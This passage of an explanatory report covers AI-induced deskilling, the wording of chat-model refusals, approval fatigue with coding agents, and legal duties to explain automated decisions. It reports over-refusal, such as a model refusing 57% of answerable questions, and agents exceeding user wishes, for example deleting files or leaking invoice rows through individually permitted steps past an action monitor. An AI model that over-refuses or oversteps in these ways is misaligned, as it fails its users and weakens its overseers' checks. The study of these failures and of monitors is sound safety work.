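When people do badly after losing the system, the tester should check whether they have lost skill or motivation. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading problems, about half of them with AI help at first. On the final problems, which everyone did alone, the AI group solved 76% and the others 89%. The AI group also skipped more problems, so part of the gap may come from giving up. Counting skipped problems separately from wrong answers would help the tester distinguish lost motivation from lost skill.

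Wrong warnings test understanding only when they are mixed with correct ones of similar difficulty, because someone who distrusts every warning will also reject the wrong ones. Testers should use them in a simulation and tell people afterwards which warnings were wrong.

Predicting flags is easy when flags are rare. The detector in the worked example flagged 67 actions in 1,000, so a person who always answered "no flag" would be right 93% of the time. The tester should use equal numbers of flagged and unflagged cases.

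The tester also needs to ask why, because people can often predict an AI's output without being able to state its rule, or state the rule without being able to apply it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 23 participants predicted an AI's output correctly at least 80% of the time, but only 12 of them could state the rule it followed. Nine stated a wrong rule and two saw no pattern. In one group, 17 participants stated the rule correctly, but nine of them fell short of 80% when applying it. The researchers accepted fairly vague statements of the rule, which may explain some of these cases.

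Even a person who passes both halves may understand only how the system works. A doctor who had studied the pneumonia model could predict that it would rate asthma patients as low risk, and could explain why, without noticing that this was a dangerous mistake. So the tester should ask two questions about each case, whether the system will flag it and whether it is harmful, and include some cases where the answers differ.

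### What people learn from advice

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) used the removal test to compare ways of giving advice. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each nutrition fact, for example that avocados are high in fat, came up in three questions about different meals. Participants answered the first before any help, the second with help, and the third without it. A simulated AI that was always right helped with some facts. For comparison, participants got no AI help with other facts and learned only whether each answer was correct.

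The table shows how much of the possible improvement people made, so 100% would mean going from their starting score to a perfect one.

| Help from the AI | Improvement with the help | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards on facts without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanation together | 34% | 21% | 19% |
| Own answer first, then advice and explanation | 39% | 12% | 16% |
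| Explanation alone | 42% | 34% | 14% |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers while they were receiving it, but only the explanation without a recommended answer led to measurable learning. People who read only that avocados are high in fat had to work out which meal to choose. Gajos and Mamykina think this effort produced the learning. A second sample of participants gave the same results. People who enjoy hard thinking learned more from the explanation alone than people who don't.

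Deciding before seeing the AI's advice did not help people learn, although Buçinca and colleagues had found that it reduced overreliance. People may reject wrong advice because they trust their first answer, without taking in the explanation.

A warning system usually can't hide its verdict and let people work out the danger for themselves. But Gajos and Mamykina also tested a method that needs no AI advice, in which people answered alone and then learned whether they were right and why. These participants improved by 32% to 35%, about as much as with the explanation alone. A phone could therefore warn the customer during the call and explain the scam afterwards, once someone had confirmed it. However, nobody in these experiments received advice without an explanation, and the final questions came within minutes, so the results provide little evidence about unexplained warnings or lasting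 knowledge.

### Learning to imitate the system

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked whether people learn more when advice is rarer. Their 1,096 participants each estimated how likely each of 50 people awaiting trial was to break the terms of their release. Most participants made their own estimate first and could revise it if they then saw an algorithm's estimate. One group saw the algorithm's estimate every time. Another group saw it only when a second model predicted that it was likely to be better than the participant's, which happened in 37% of cases.

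When participants never saw advice, their first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 52% of cases. This rose to 58% when they always saw advice and 62% when they saw it selectively. The increase may not reflect learning, because a participant who copied the algorithm's estimates exactly would score 100% on the same measure. Noti and Chen found only a weak improvement when they compared the first estimates with what the people awaiting trial had actually done.

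Constant advice also made people almost stop giving risk estimates of zero, which the algorithm never gave. Participants without advice gave them in 10.5% of cases, and these estimates were more accurate than their average. Participants who got selective advice still gave them 11% of the time.

Newer studies of AI help test assistance that people request instead of fixed advice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. The researchers varied the price of asking, and people asked more when it was low. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, and their scores with it overstated what they could do alone. People who find puzzles hard probably ask more often, so the researchers used a statistical model to allow for starting ability. In that model, people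 who did more of the reasoning themselves gained more skill.

The kind of help may matter as much as the amount. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Bianchi, Zou and Zhou, 2026) describes two studies of problem-solving games, with 139 and 111 participants. People later did better alone if the AI had explained the current state of the problem, and worse if it had supplied the next move. These are correlations, and stronger players may simply ask better questions. But the results fit the meal experiments, in which people learned from information only when it came without the answer.

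### Errors that outlast the system

Experiments at the University of Deusto in Spain come closer to testing warnings that give no reasons. Participants played doctors deciding whether tissue samples showed a fictitious disease. A sample was positive if it had more cells of one colour than of the other, and participants practised until they could apply this rule. An AI then labelled 60 samples "positive" or "negative" without giving a reason, and it always mislabelled those with a 60–40 or 40–60 split. Afterwards, participants classified 25 more samples alone. In 2023, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had found that people kept making the AI's mistake when they no longer saw its labels.

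*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether a caution would prevent this. In the last of three experiments, 243 people either worked with the AI after reading that such systems can be biased and make errors, worked with it without reading that caution, or worked alone throughout. The table shows how often they misjudged the kind of sample that the AI always mislabelled.

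| | First 60 samples | Last 25 samples, no AI for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a caution | 32% | 15% |
| AI without a caution | 35% | 24% |
| No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The AI caused many errors that people would not have made alone, and some of them persisted. It is less clear whether the caution helped. The two groups that used AI did not differ significantly at the end, but Vicente and Matute conclude that the caution helped because only the group without it still made significantly more errors than people who had never had AI. An earlier experiment with 198 people provides better evidence for the caution. Those who read it made fewer errors overall and about half as many after the AI was gone (roughly 14% versus 28%).

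The final samples also included new ones with equal numbers of light and dark cells, which have no right answer. In the last experiment, people who had used the AI leaned towards its mistake on these samples more than people who had not, so they had apparently done more than memorise a few of its labels. The caution made no significant difference to this tendency in the two earlier experiments.

Most participants knew that the AI could be wrong. More than 80% of those who used it in the last experiment said they had noticed errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. A company therefore can't assume that staff who know a system's error rate will avoid adopting its errors. These participants also had a simple rule they could use instead, while a trainee who learns a job from an AI's labels may have no way to correct them.

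### Finding growths without the AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The mark shows where to look but not what is wrong there, so the doctor has to judge the spot by eye.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The clinics then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

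Loss of skill is one explanation. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov offered another in a letter to the journal. They argued that doctors who use AI may wait for its marks instead of searching systematically, and pointed to an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the image when the AI was on. Such doctors trust the absence of a mark and treat an unmarked stretch of bowel as clear. On this account, if the habit carries over to days when the AI is off, they will miss growths because they have become less vigilant, although they still understand how to recognise them.

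The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained, but the patients could have differed in other ways. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect how much they found.

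Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had earlier without it. The AI may have made up for only part of a real loss of skill, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the difference may be due to chance.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the further objection that the doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas per patient, though one might expect them to if they had lost skill. This objection is weaker because advanced adenomas tend to be larger, and a less vigilant doctor might miss only the small ones. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

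A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
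|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors found significantly more with the AI's marks. After adjustment for differences between patients, almost none of this gain remained once the AI was gone, so they had not learned to find more by themselves.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the loss may be a temporary habit. But the Norwegian result is too imprecise to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points, close to the Polish fall of six, to a rise of about two. The Norwegian trial also had no comparison group that never used AI. It ran from November 2021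 to June 2025, and the less experienced doctors were still gaining practice in that time, which could have hidden a loss.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a study at a single centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Pedersen and colleagues report that detection without AI held steady, though doctors may also have improved for other reasons over those three years. So far there is no good evidence that AI marks either cause lasting harm to doctors' skill or improve it.

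### Better teams and weaker members

AI that marks suspicious spots can help doctors while they are using it. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. The AI marked suspicious areas on the images and gave each examination a risk score, which helped determine whether one radiologist or two would read it. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and gave no more false alarms.

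The trial is strong evidence about how well radiologists work with AI, but it provides no evidence about how well they could work alone afterwards. It randomly assigned women, not radiologists, so it did not compare radiologists who had used AI with radiologists who never had. The Polish study examined individual skill, but its design was much weaker. The two findings could both be true, since radiologists can find more cancers with AI while becoming worse at finding them alone.

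Budzyń and colleagues point out that a loss of skill could make AI look better than it is. If doctors in a trial use AI for some patients and not for others, and they get worse at working without it, the AI's apparent benefit grows because it is being compared with their weakened unaided work. A trial can avoid this by also including doctors who never use the AI.

### When the loss of skill matters

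Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, describe its result as skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. The researchers argue that this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool is absent, degraded or misleading.

Suppose a doctor who has never used AI finds 70 of every 100 dangerous growths. With AI the doctor finds 80, but once used to it, the doctor finds only 65 when it is off. Overall, the doctor still finds more growths than before unless the AI is off more than two-thirds of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show that a modest loss of skill is a poor reason to reject a system that works well and is nearly always available.

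*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) observes that routine loss of skill looks harmless only while AI is always available and reliable. A hospital may lose its software in a cyberattack, when staff are already under strain. A system may also keep running but be wrong, as when a scam detector misses a new kind of scam. People then need their own judgment to notice the mistake, and anyone who has picked up the system's errors will not notice it.

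Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI off. In the example, switching off the AI for 5% of real patients would cause the doctor to miss about one in every 200 growths they would otherwise have found. Even if this practice preserved all of the doctor's skill, it would be worthwhile only if the AI was also unavailable for about 10% of patients for other reasons. Practising on recorded examinations avoids that loss and lets the hospital safely include wrong marks.

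Trainees need this practice most, because they may never acquire the skill that an experienced doctor could lose. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study of 52 novice programmers in which those with AI help understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading code and finding errors, and did not work significantly faster. The less experienced Norwegian doctors also got the most help from the AI's marks, so their results with it were the least reliable indication of how well they could do alone. A hospital should therefore test trainees without the AI before letting them work unsupervised.

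## Wording a chat model's refusals and an agent's approval requests

A hospital can train its staff to use a warning system and to work without it, but nobody trains the public to respond when a chat model refuses a request or a software agent asks for permission. Most of the guidance people need therefore has to be in the message itself. Poor wording in a refusal mostly leaves people frustrated or stuck, but in an approval request it can lead them to approve a harmful action.

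### How people rate refusals

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments in which people disliked curt refusals. Wester and colleagues (2024) found that brief denials frustrated people more than refusals that gave some information or pointed them elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that people viewed explained refusals more favourably than flat ones, though they still preferred to get what they had asked for. Nahar and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations still help when a model refuses often.

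Their 599 American participants each put 18 questions, on subjects such as health and law, to what looked like a live AI, but the researchers had prepared all the replies in advance. Some replies were correct and some were false. Two of the five groups also saw two refusals, two saw four, and one saw none. The bare refusal was "I'm unable to answer that question." The explained one added either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. The table shows how satisfied people were with the refusals, on a scale from 1 to 5.

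| | Bare refusal | Explained refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals in 18 replies | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals in 18 replies | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The explanation made a clear difference only when refusals were rare, and the smaller rise in the second row was not statistically significant. Even the best-rated refusals did poorly. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they could partly tell that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones.

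The explanations may have had less effect after four refusals because people tired of rereading them, rather than of being refused. The researchers used only two explanations, so people who saw two refusals read each explanation once, while people who saw four read each twice. An experiment with four different explanations could separate the effects of repetition and frequency. In an exploratory question at the end, people who had seen explanations also thought less badly of AI refusals in general, whether they had seen two refusals or four.

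A more serious problem is that the explanations were invented. The questions came from a test with known answers, and the researchers chose which ones the AI would refuse and what reason it would give. People were more satisfied with a refusal when it came with a false reason, much as people at the photocopier gave way when they heard an empty one. A high rating for an explained refusal is therefore not evidence that the explanation was informative.

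Nahar and colleagues found no sign that a model's answers gain credibility when it sometimes admits ignorance. Participants rated the answers of a model that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a model that never did. Refusing didn't lower people's overall rating of the model either, except among those with a strong need for definite answers, who rated models that refused about 0.4 points lower. These people were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so a developer who cut back on refusals to please them would expose them to errors they are less likely to notice.

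The same conflict can arise in training, because developers use people's ratings to teach models which replies to give. If people prefer a confident guess to an honest refusal, the model may learn to guess. But a model can also refuse too often. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers when it did answer, but refused 57% of the questions that had an answer.

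### Refusals that accuse

The refusals in that experiment were all about missing knowledge, but a refusal on safety grounds can also imply that the person has asked for something wrong. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 chat models and sorted the refusals by the reason given: none, inability, the developer's rules, or the wrongness of the request. Most of the models relied on the wrongness of the request. They often softened the refusal by offering a safer alternative, but seldom by showing tact or sympathy. In 2% of cases, a filter returned only an error message.

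A moral reason does tell a person why the model refused, and it may be fair when the request is harmful, as all 200 of these were meant to be. It does harm when the model misjudges the request. If a model's refusals had the precision of the detector in the worked example, 49 of every 67 people given a moral reason would have asked for something harmless. Citing the developer's rules avoids this problem, because that reason can be true whatever the person intended.

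In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe how such misjudgments feel to people who use chat models for mental health support. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six users and ten professionals. One man, talking about ageing, remarked that a single drink now made him tired. The model replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt it was no longer on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. Another user said the first refusals she received had made her feel ashamed. One professional warned that someone who already feels hopeless may conclude that even the AI doesn't want to help.

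Tang and colleagues distinguish hard refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", from soft ones, in which the model steers the conversation to another topic. One user thought soft refusals can be gentler for newcomers, but she had come to prefer hard ones because she could at least tell that something she had said had triggered the refusal. People can't dispute a soft refusal they don't notice, which is also a problem with invisible safeguards.

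Users preferred wording that presented the limit as the system's rather than theirs. One liked an apology from the companion app Replika, which says it is "still learning how to talk about this topic." That message is good if it is true, but if the company has ruled the topic out, it leads users to expect an answer later. Another user proposed a safer message, in which the model says that it is an AI, can make mistakes and doesn't want to hurt anyone with them.

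Users and professionals also wanted the model to find out what a person meant before refusing. One question would have shown that the man talking about his drinking wasn't asking for medical advice. Clarifying questions are most useful where the likely error is a misunderstanding, because people who intend misuse can lie in reply.

Many refusals end with a suggestion to seek professional help, and interviewees differed in their views of this. A man who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre was angry when the model sent him for help, but later thought it had been right. Another felt infantilised because he already knew that doctors existed. A third avoided crisis lines because she feared for her privacy and knew that a call could bring the police to her door. The professionals still generally supported referrals because they considered a chat model too unpredictable in a crisis.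 A referral is more likely to help if the model offers more than one option and asks which ones the person can reach.

The interviews describe how refusals can hurt people but don't measure how often this happens. Only 13 of the 32 users surveyed had ever encountered a refusal when seeking this kind of support, and the researchers took many of their scenarios from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences. When participants rated refusal scenarios on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users' ratings averaged 3.6 and professionals' averaged 4.1, both close to the middle.

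### What the developers' guidelines ask for

Under *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), as described earlier, a user can count on learning that Claude has refused but not on learning why. The document also says that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'", so a refusal needs a justification even if the user never hears it. It warns that a model taught always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs. The man who felt infantilised made much the same complaint.

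Anthropic sets a higher standard for explaining its rules to Claude than for Claude explaining refusals to users. Askell and colleagues try to explain every rule they give the model, partly because they think a few well-understood rules carry over to new situations better than unexplained constraints do. Users who get a refusal without a reason have the problem Anthropic wants to spare Claude, because they know that one request was out of bounds but can't work out which others are.

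Some of Anthropic's more specific instructions favour brevity. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. In the one for Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier version of the current model, Anthropic tells Claude that if a conversation feels risky, "saying less and giving shorter replies is safer". That may well reduce the chance of revealing a harmful detail, but it also encourages the curt denials that Wester and colleagues found most frustrating. An instruction to limit harmful detail rather than length could avoid both problems, since two sentences are enough to say what the model won't do and where else to ask.

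In the October 2025 version of its guidelines, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to follow instructions except in certain categories that "require refusal or safe completion". In a safe completion, the model meets as much of the person's need as it can and leaves out the harmful details. Zheng and colleagues found that people viewed such replies less negatively than flat refusals. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec in August 2026.

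The current version of OpenAI's model guidelines dates from 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists the five values around which OpenAI has reorganised them: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should be transparent about what they know and don't know, and should help users make their own decisions. In refusals, transparency favours an honest "I don't know" over a guess, even though people rate the guess higher. Helping users make their own decisions favours telling them enough to look for help elsewhere.

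In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Model Spec with the old one and considers them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version. Such guidelines are statements of intent, so a company choosing a chat model should test how it refuses, for instance by sorting a sample of its refusals the way Li and colleagues did.

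### When the reason has to stay secret

Sometimes a model should not give its reason because the reason would help someone do harm. That rules out less than it may seem to. The refusal can still include:

- **What the model won't do.** If a request has five parts and only one is a problem, naming that part lets the person get on with the other four. The model can name the task without revealing the phrase that triggered the refusal.
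- **That the reason is being withheld.** "I can't tell you why" is honest, and it stops the person from guessing.
- **Where else to look.**
- **Safety information that anyone should have.** Anthropic's system prompt tells Claude to decline requests for doses of illegal drugs, but to explain dangerous combinations, the signs of an overdose and when to get help.

A designer who replaced a secret reason with a harmless false one would waste users' time, though the experiment by Nahar and colleagues suggests that users would be happier with the false reason. Someone who is told that the model lacks information will supply more, and the model will refuse again.

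A refusal can refer people elsewhere, but pointing them to another source of the dangerous detail would defeat its purpose. The best referral is usually to someone who can check what the model cannot. For example, a pharmacist can ask what else a customer is taking and look at the prescription, and bank staff can verify who is calling.

If a model explains all its refusals except those that involve something sensitive, the lack of an explanation reveals where the sensitive material is. The developer can prevent this by using the same wording, with no reasons, for a whole category of refusals, including those whose reasons would be harmless to give. Some people then lose an explanation they could have had, so the category should be as narrow as possible without revealing the secret.

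### Approval fatigue

With software agents, it is the user who can refuse. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it changed a file or ran a command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, and it resembles the alert fatigue of hospital staff.

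Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of requests. About half of the active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests bypassed altogether.

A high approval rate does not show that people have stopped reading. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands, and someone who approves only 97% is rejecting many harmless ones. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than single commands. But people can reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way. Researchers would have to show people dangerous commands to find out whether they notice them.

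### Planted commands and an automated check

Anthropic tested approval requests with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval request to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did not run that command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user.

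The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Anthropic also reports how often each caught a command that the other missed, and subtraction gives the rest of this table.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The people added almost nothing to the check. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

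Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this drop may have occurred because hasty testers got through more requests and so made up more of the later group. The early figure is more troubling, because testers who had seen few requests still missed about five in six dangerous commands. Fatigue therefore can't be the main reason they failed, and asking less often would not by itself fix the problem.

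Anthropic was studying its own product, and it benefits if customers let its agent run longer without interruption. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than people working on real projects. The largest gap is that Anthropic gives no figure for false blocks in this experiment, and the hit rate means little without that figure.

Anthropic had published such a figure for an earlier version. In 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, for example by deleting something it judged to be in the way. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

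If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the check catches 83% of those, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% means that only about one block in six is correct. At that rate, if a session has 25 actions, false blocks alone would affect about 10% of sessions. Anthropic's customer Gusto saw at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic offers as evidence that the check is useful, but the figure doesn't show this unless someone finds out which blocks were correct.

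False blocks do little harm in this design because the warning goes to the agent instead of the user. The agent learns why the check blocked the action and usually finds another way to do the job. The user hears about it only if the agent asks for approval, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and a model did the grading. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans.

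The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's remarks, so that the agent's arguments can't lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic included both those remarks and the results of the agent's actions, the check did worse on the real cases. An approval request that repeats the agent's account of why an action is safe exposes the person reading it to the same persuasion.

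### What an approval request should show

A request can also mislead when every word of it is true, because the danger may lie in something the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. The agent copies individual invoice rows into report.csv, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains individual rows.

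Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests to 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every participant made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe. The third version added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts but put the relevant ones together. It quoted the instruction, stated what the action would result in, and linked that statement to the supporting steps in the log. It included no verdict on whether the action broke the instruction, so participants had to judge that themselves.

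| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact action, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, linked to the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is unclear whether the linked version improved on the log. After adjustment for differences between the cases, it reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The evidence that linking saves time is a little stronger. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either version, so a single sentence about the result may be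 too short for complicated cases.

Approvals of legitimate requests also fell by about six percentage points from the first version to the last. That loss is small relative to the benefit when half the requests are unsafe, but larger when unsafe requests are rare. If one request in 100 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, then over 10,000 requests the linked version would prevent about 31 unsafe approvals and cause about 580 needless denials, or 19 for each unsafe approval prevented. It would also add around 17 seconds of reading to each request. This trade-off is worthwhile for a payment or a confidential file, but not for renaming a folder.

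People probably wouldn't behave the same way, however. With the short description, the volunteers caught 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. The tasks and the people were different, but the gap is probably partly because the volunteers saw an unsafe request every other time, while the testers saw one in a whole session. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare.

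A linked request is also only as reliable as the record behind it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file came from without relying on the agent's own account. It caught 89% of violations in 120 test cases that contained one, and gave false alerts in 4% of 120 harmless cases. Of the 80 violations that only earlier steps could reveal, it caught 86% with a complete record but 64% when part of the record was missing. In the experiment with volunteers, the statements about the result were always correct, so the experiment did not test whether people would notice a wrong one.

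The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In 120 runs with one of the two small agents tested, this cut the unsafe actions carried out from 52 to six and the legitimate tasks completed from 104 to 100. The monitor gives a separate verdict of "unknown" when its records are incomplete, and Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. If an automated check settles the clear cases, people get fewer requests and have more reason to read each one.

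### Two messages rewritten

Suppose a woman asks a chat model how to get into her late father's email account, where he kept his insurance papers. A bare refusal would be:

> I can't help with that.

An improved version might read:

> I can't help you get past the login. I can't check who owns an account, so I say no to everyone who asks this. The email provider can check, and many have a process for relatives of someone who has died. I can help you write to the provider, or list other places where his insurer may have sent papers.

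This wording names the one thing the model won't do and treats her like everyone else, so it doesn't accuse her of anything. It refers her to someone who can verify her story and offers help she can accept at once. The second sentence belongs only if it states the real rule. If the reason had to stay secret, the model could replace that sentence with "I can't tell you why" and leave the rest unchanged.

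For the agent with the invoices, a bare approval request would be:

> Send report.csv to the auditor? Allow / Deny

An improved version, adapted from the linked display, might read:

> **Your instruction:** "Send the auditor summary totals only."
>
> **Next action:** Email report.csv to the auditor.
>
> **Result:** The auditor would receive 214 individual invoice rows. (Open the file / See the steps that created it)
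>
> Don't send / Make a file with totals only / Send anyway

The display in the experiment stated that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows," which would also be true of a correct file of totals. The rewritten request therefore describes the file's contents, based on the recorded file, and omits the agent's own description. It also adds a middle option, because a person who can only allow or deny may approve a bad file just to get the job finished.

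## Meeting legal duties to give reasons

No general law requires AI warnings to come with reasons. None of the laws described here obliged Google to tell Majik why his phone displayed an alert, and he was free to ignore it. Legal duties usually begin when an organisation uses a flag to act against someone, for example by refusing a loan or removing a post. The organisation then has to know who has a right to a reason, which flags create that right, how much detail is enough and when the reason is due. This section describes the law as of December 2026.

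### Who has a right to a reason

Most of these laws protect the person affected by the decision. The main one in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

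Two newer EU laws also require explanations. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services, such as social networks, to give a statement of reasons to users whose posts or accounts they restrict. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles people to reasons when a lender turns them down.

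Other rules protect the professional who gets the warning. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and override it. This helps a loan officer question a flag, but it doesn't directly help the applicant. The article requires only general supervision, not a detailed check of each decision, according to the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual that Austria's social affairs ministry commissioned for companies.

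Sometimes one company computes a score and another acts on it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The agency can't avoid the duty to give reasons by arguing that the lender made the final choice. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center expects the same result under Article 86, with the agency treated as the deployer.

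### Which flags create the right

Under the GDPR, whether a bank must explain its model's logic to a loan applicant depends on how much of the decision a person really makes. If a loan officer weighs each application and often departs from the model's flag, the decision is not solely automated, and the applicant may have no right to that explanation. If the officer refuses everyone the model flags, the bank will struggle to show that a human decides. The bank therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to know how often its staff overrule the model.

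Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make with an AI system's help, if its output plays more than a subordinate role. But it applies only to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes credit scoring and pricing for life and health insurance. The credit entry excludes fraud detection, so a customer whose bank refuses a loan because of a low credit score has a stronger claim under Article 86 than one whose bank freezes their account on suspicion of fraud. The second customer would have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

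The duty to give reasons under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies when a service removes or demotes content, stops payments or suspends accounts because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. It applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. A chat model's refusal probably falls outside this duty, because it does not restrict anything the user has posted.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit owes the applicant reasons, whether the decision came from a branch manager, a points table or a neural network.

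### How much detail is enough

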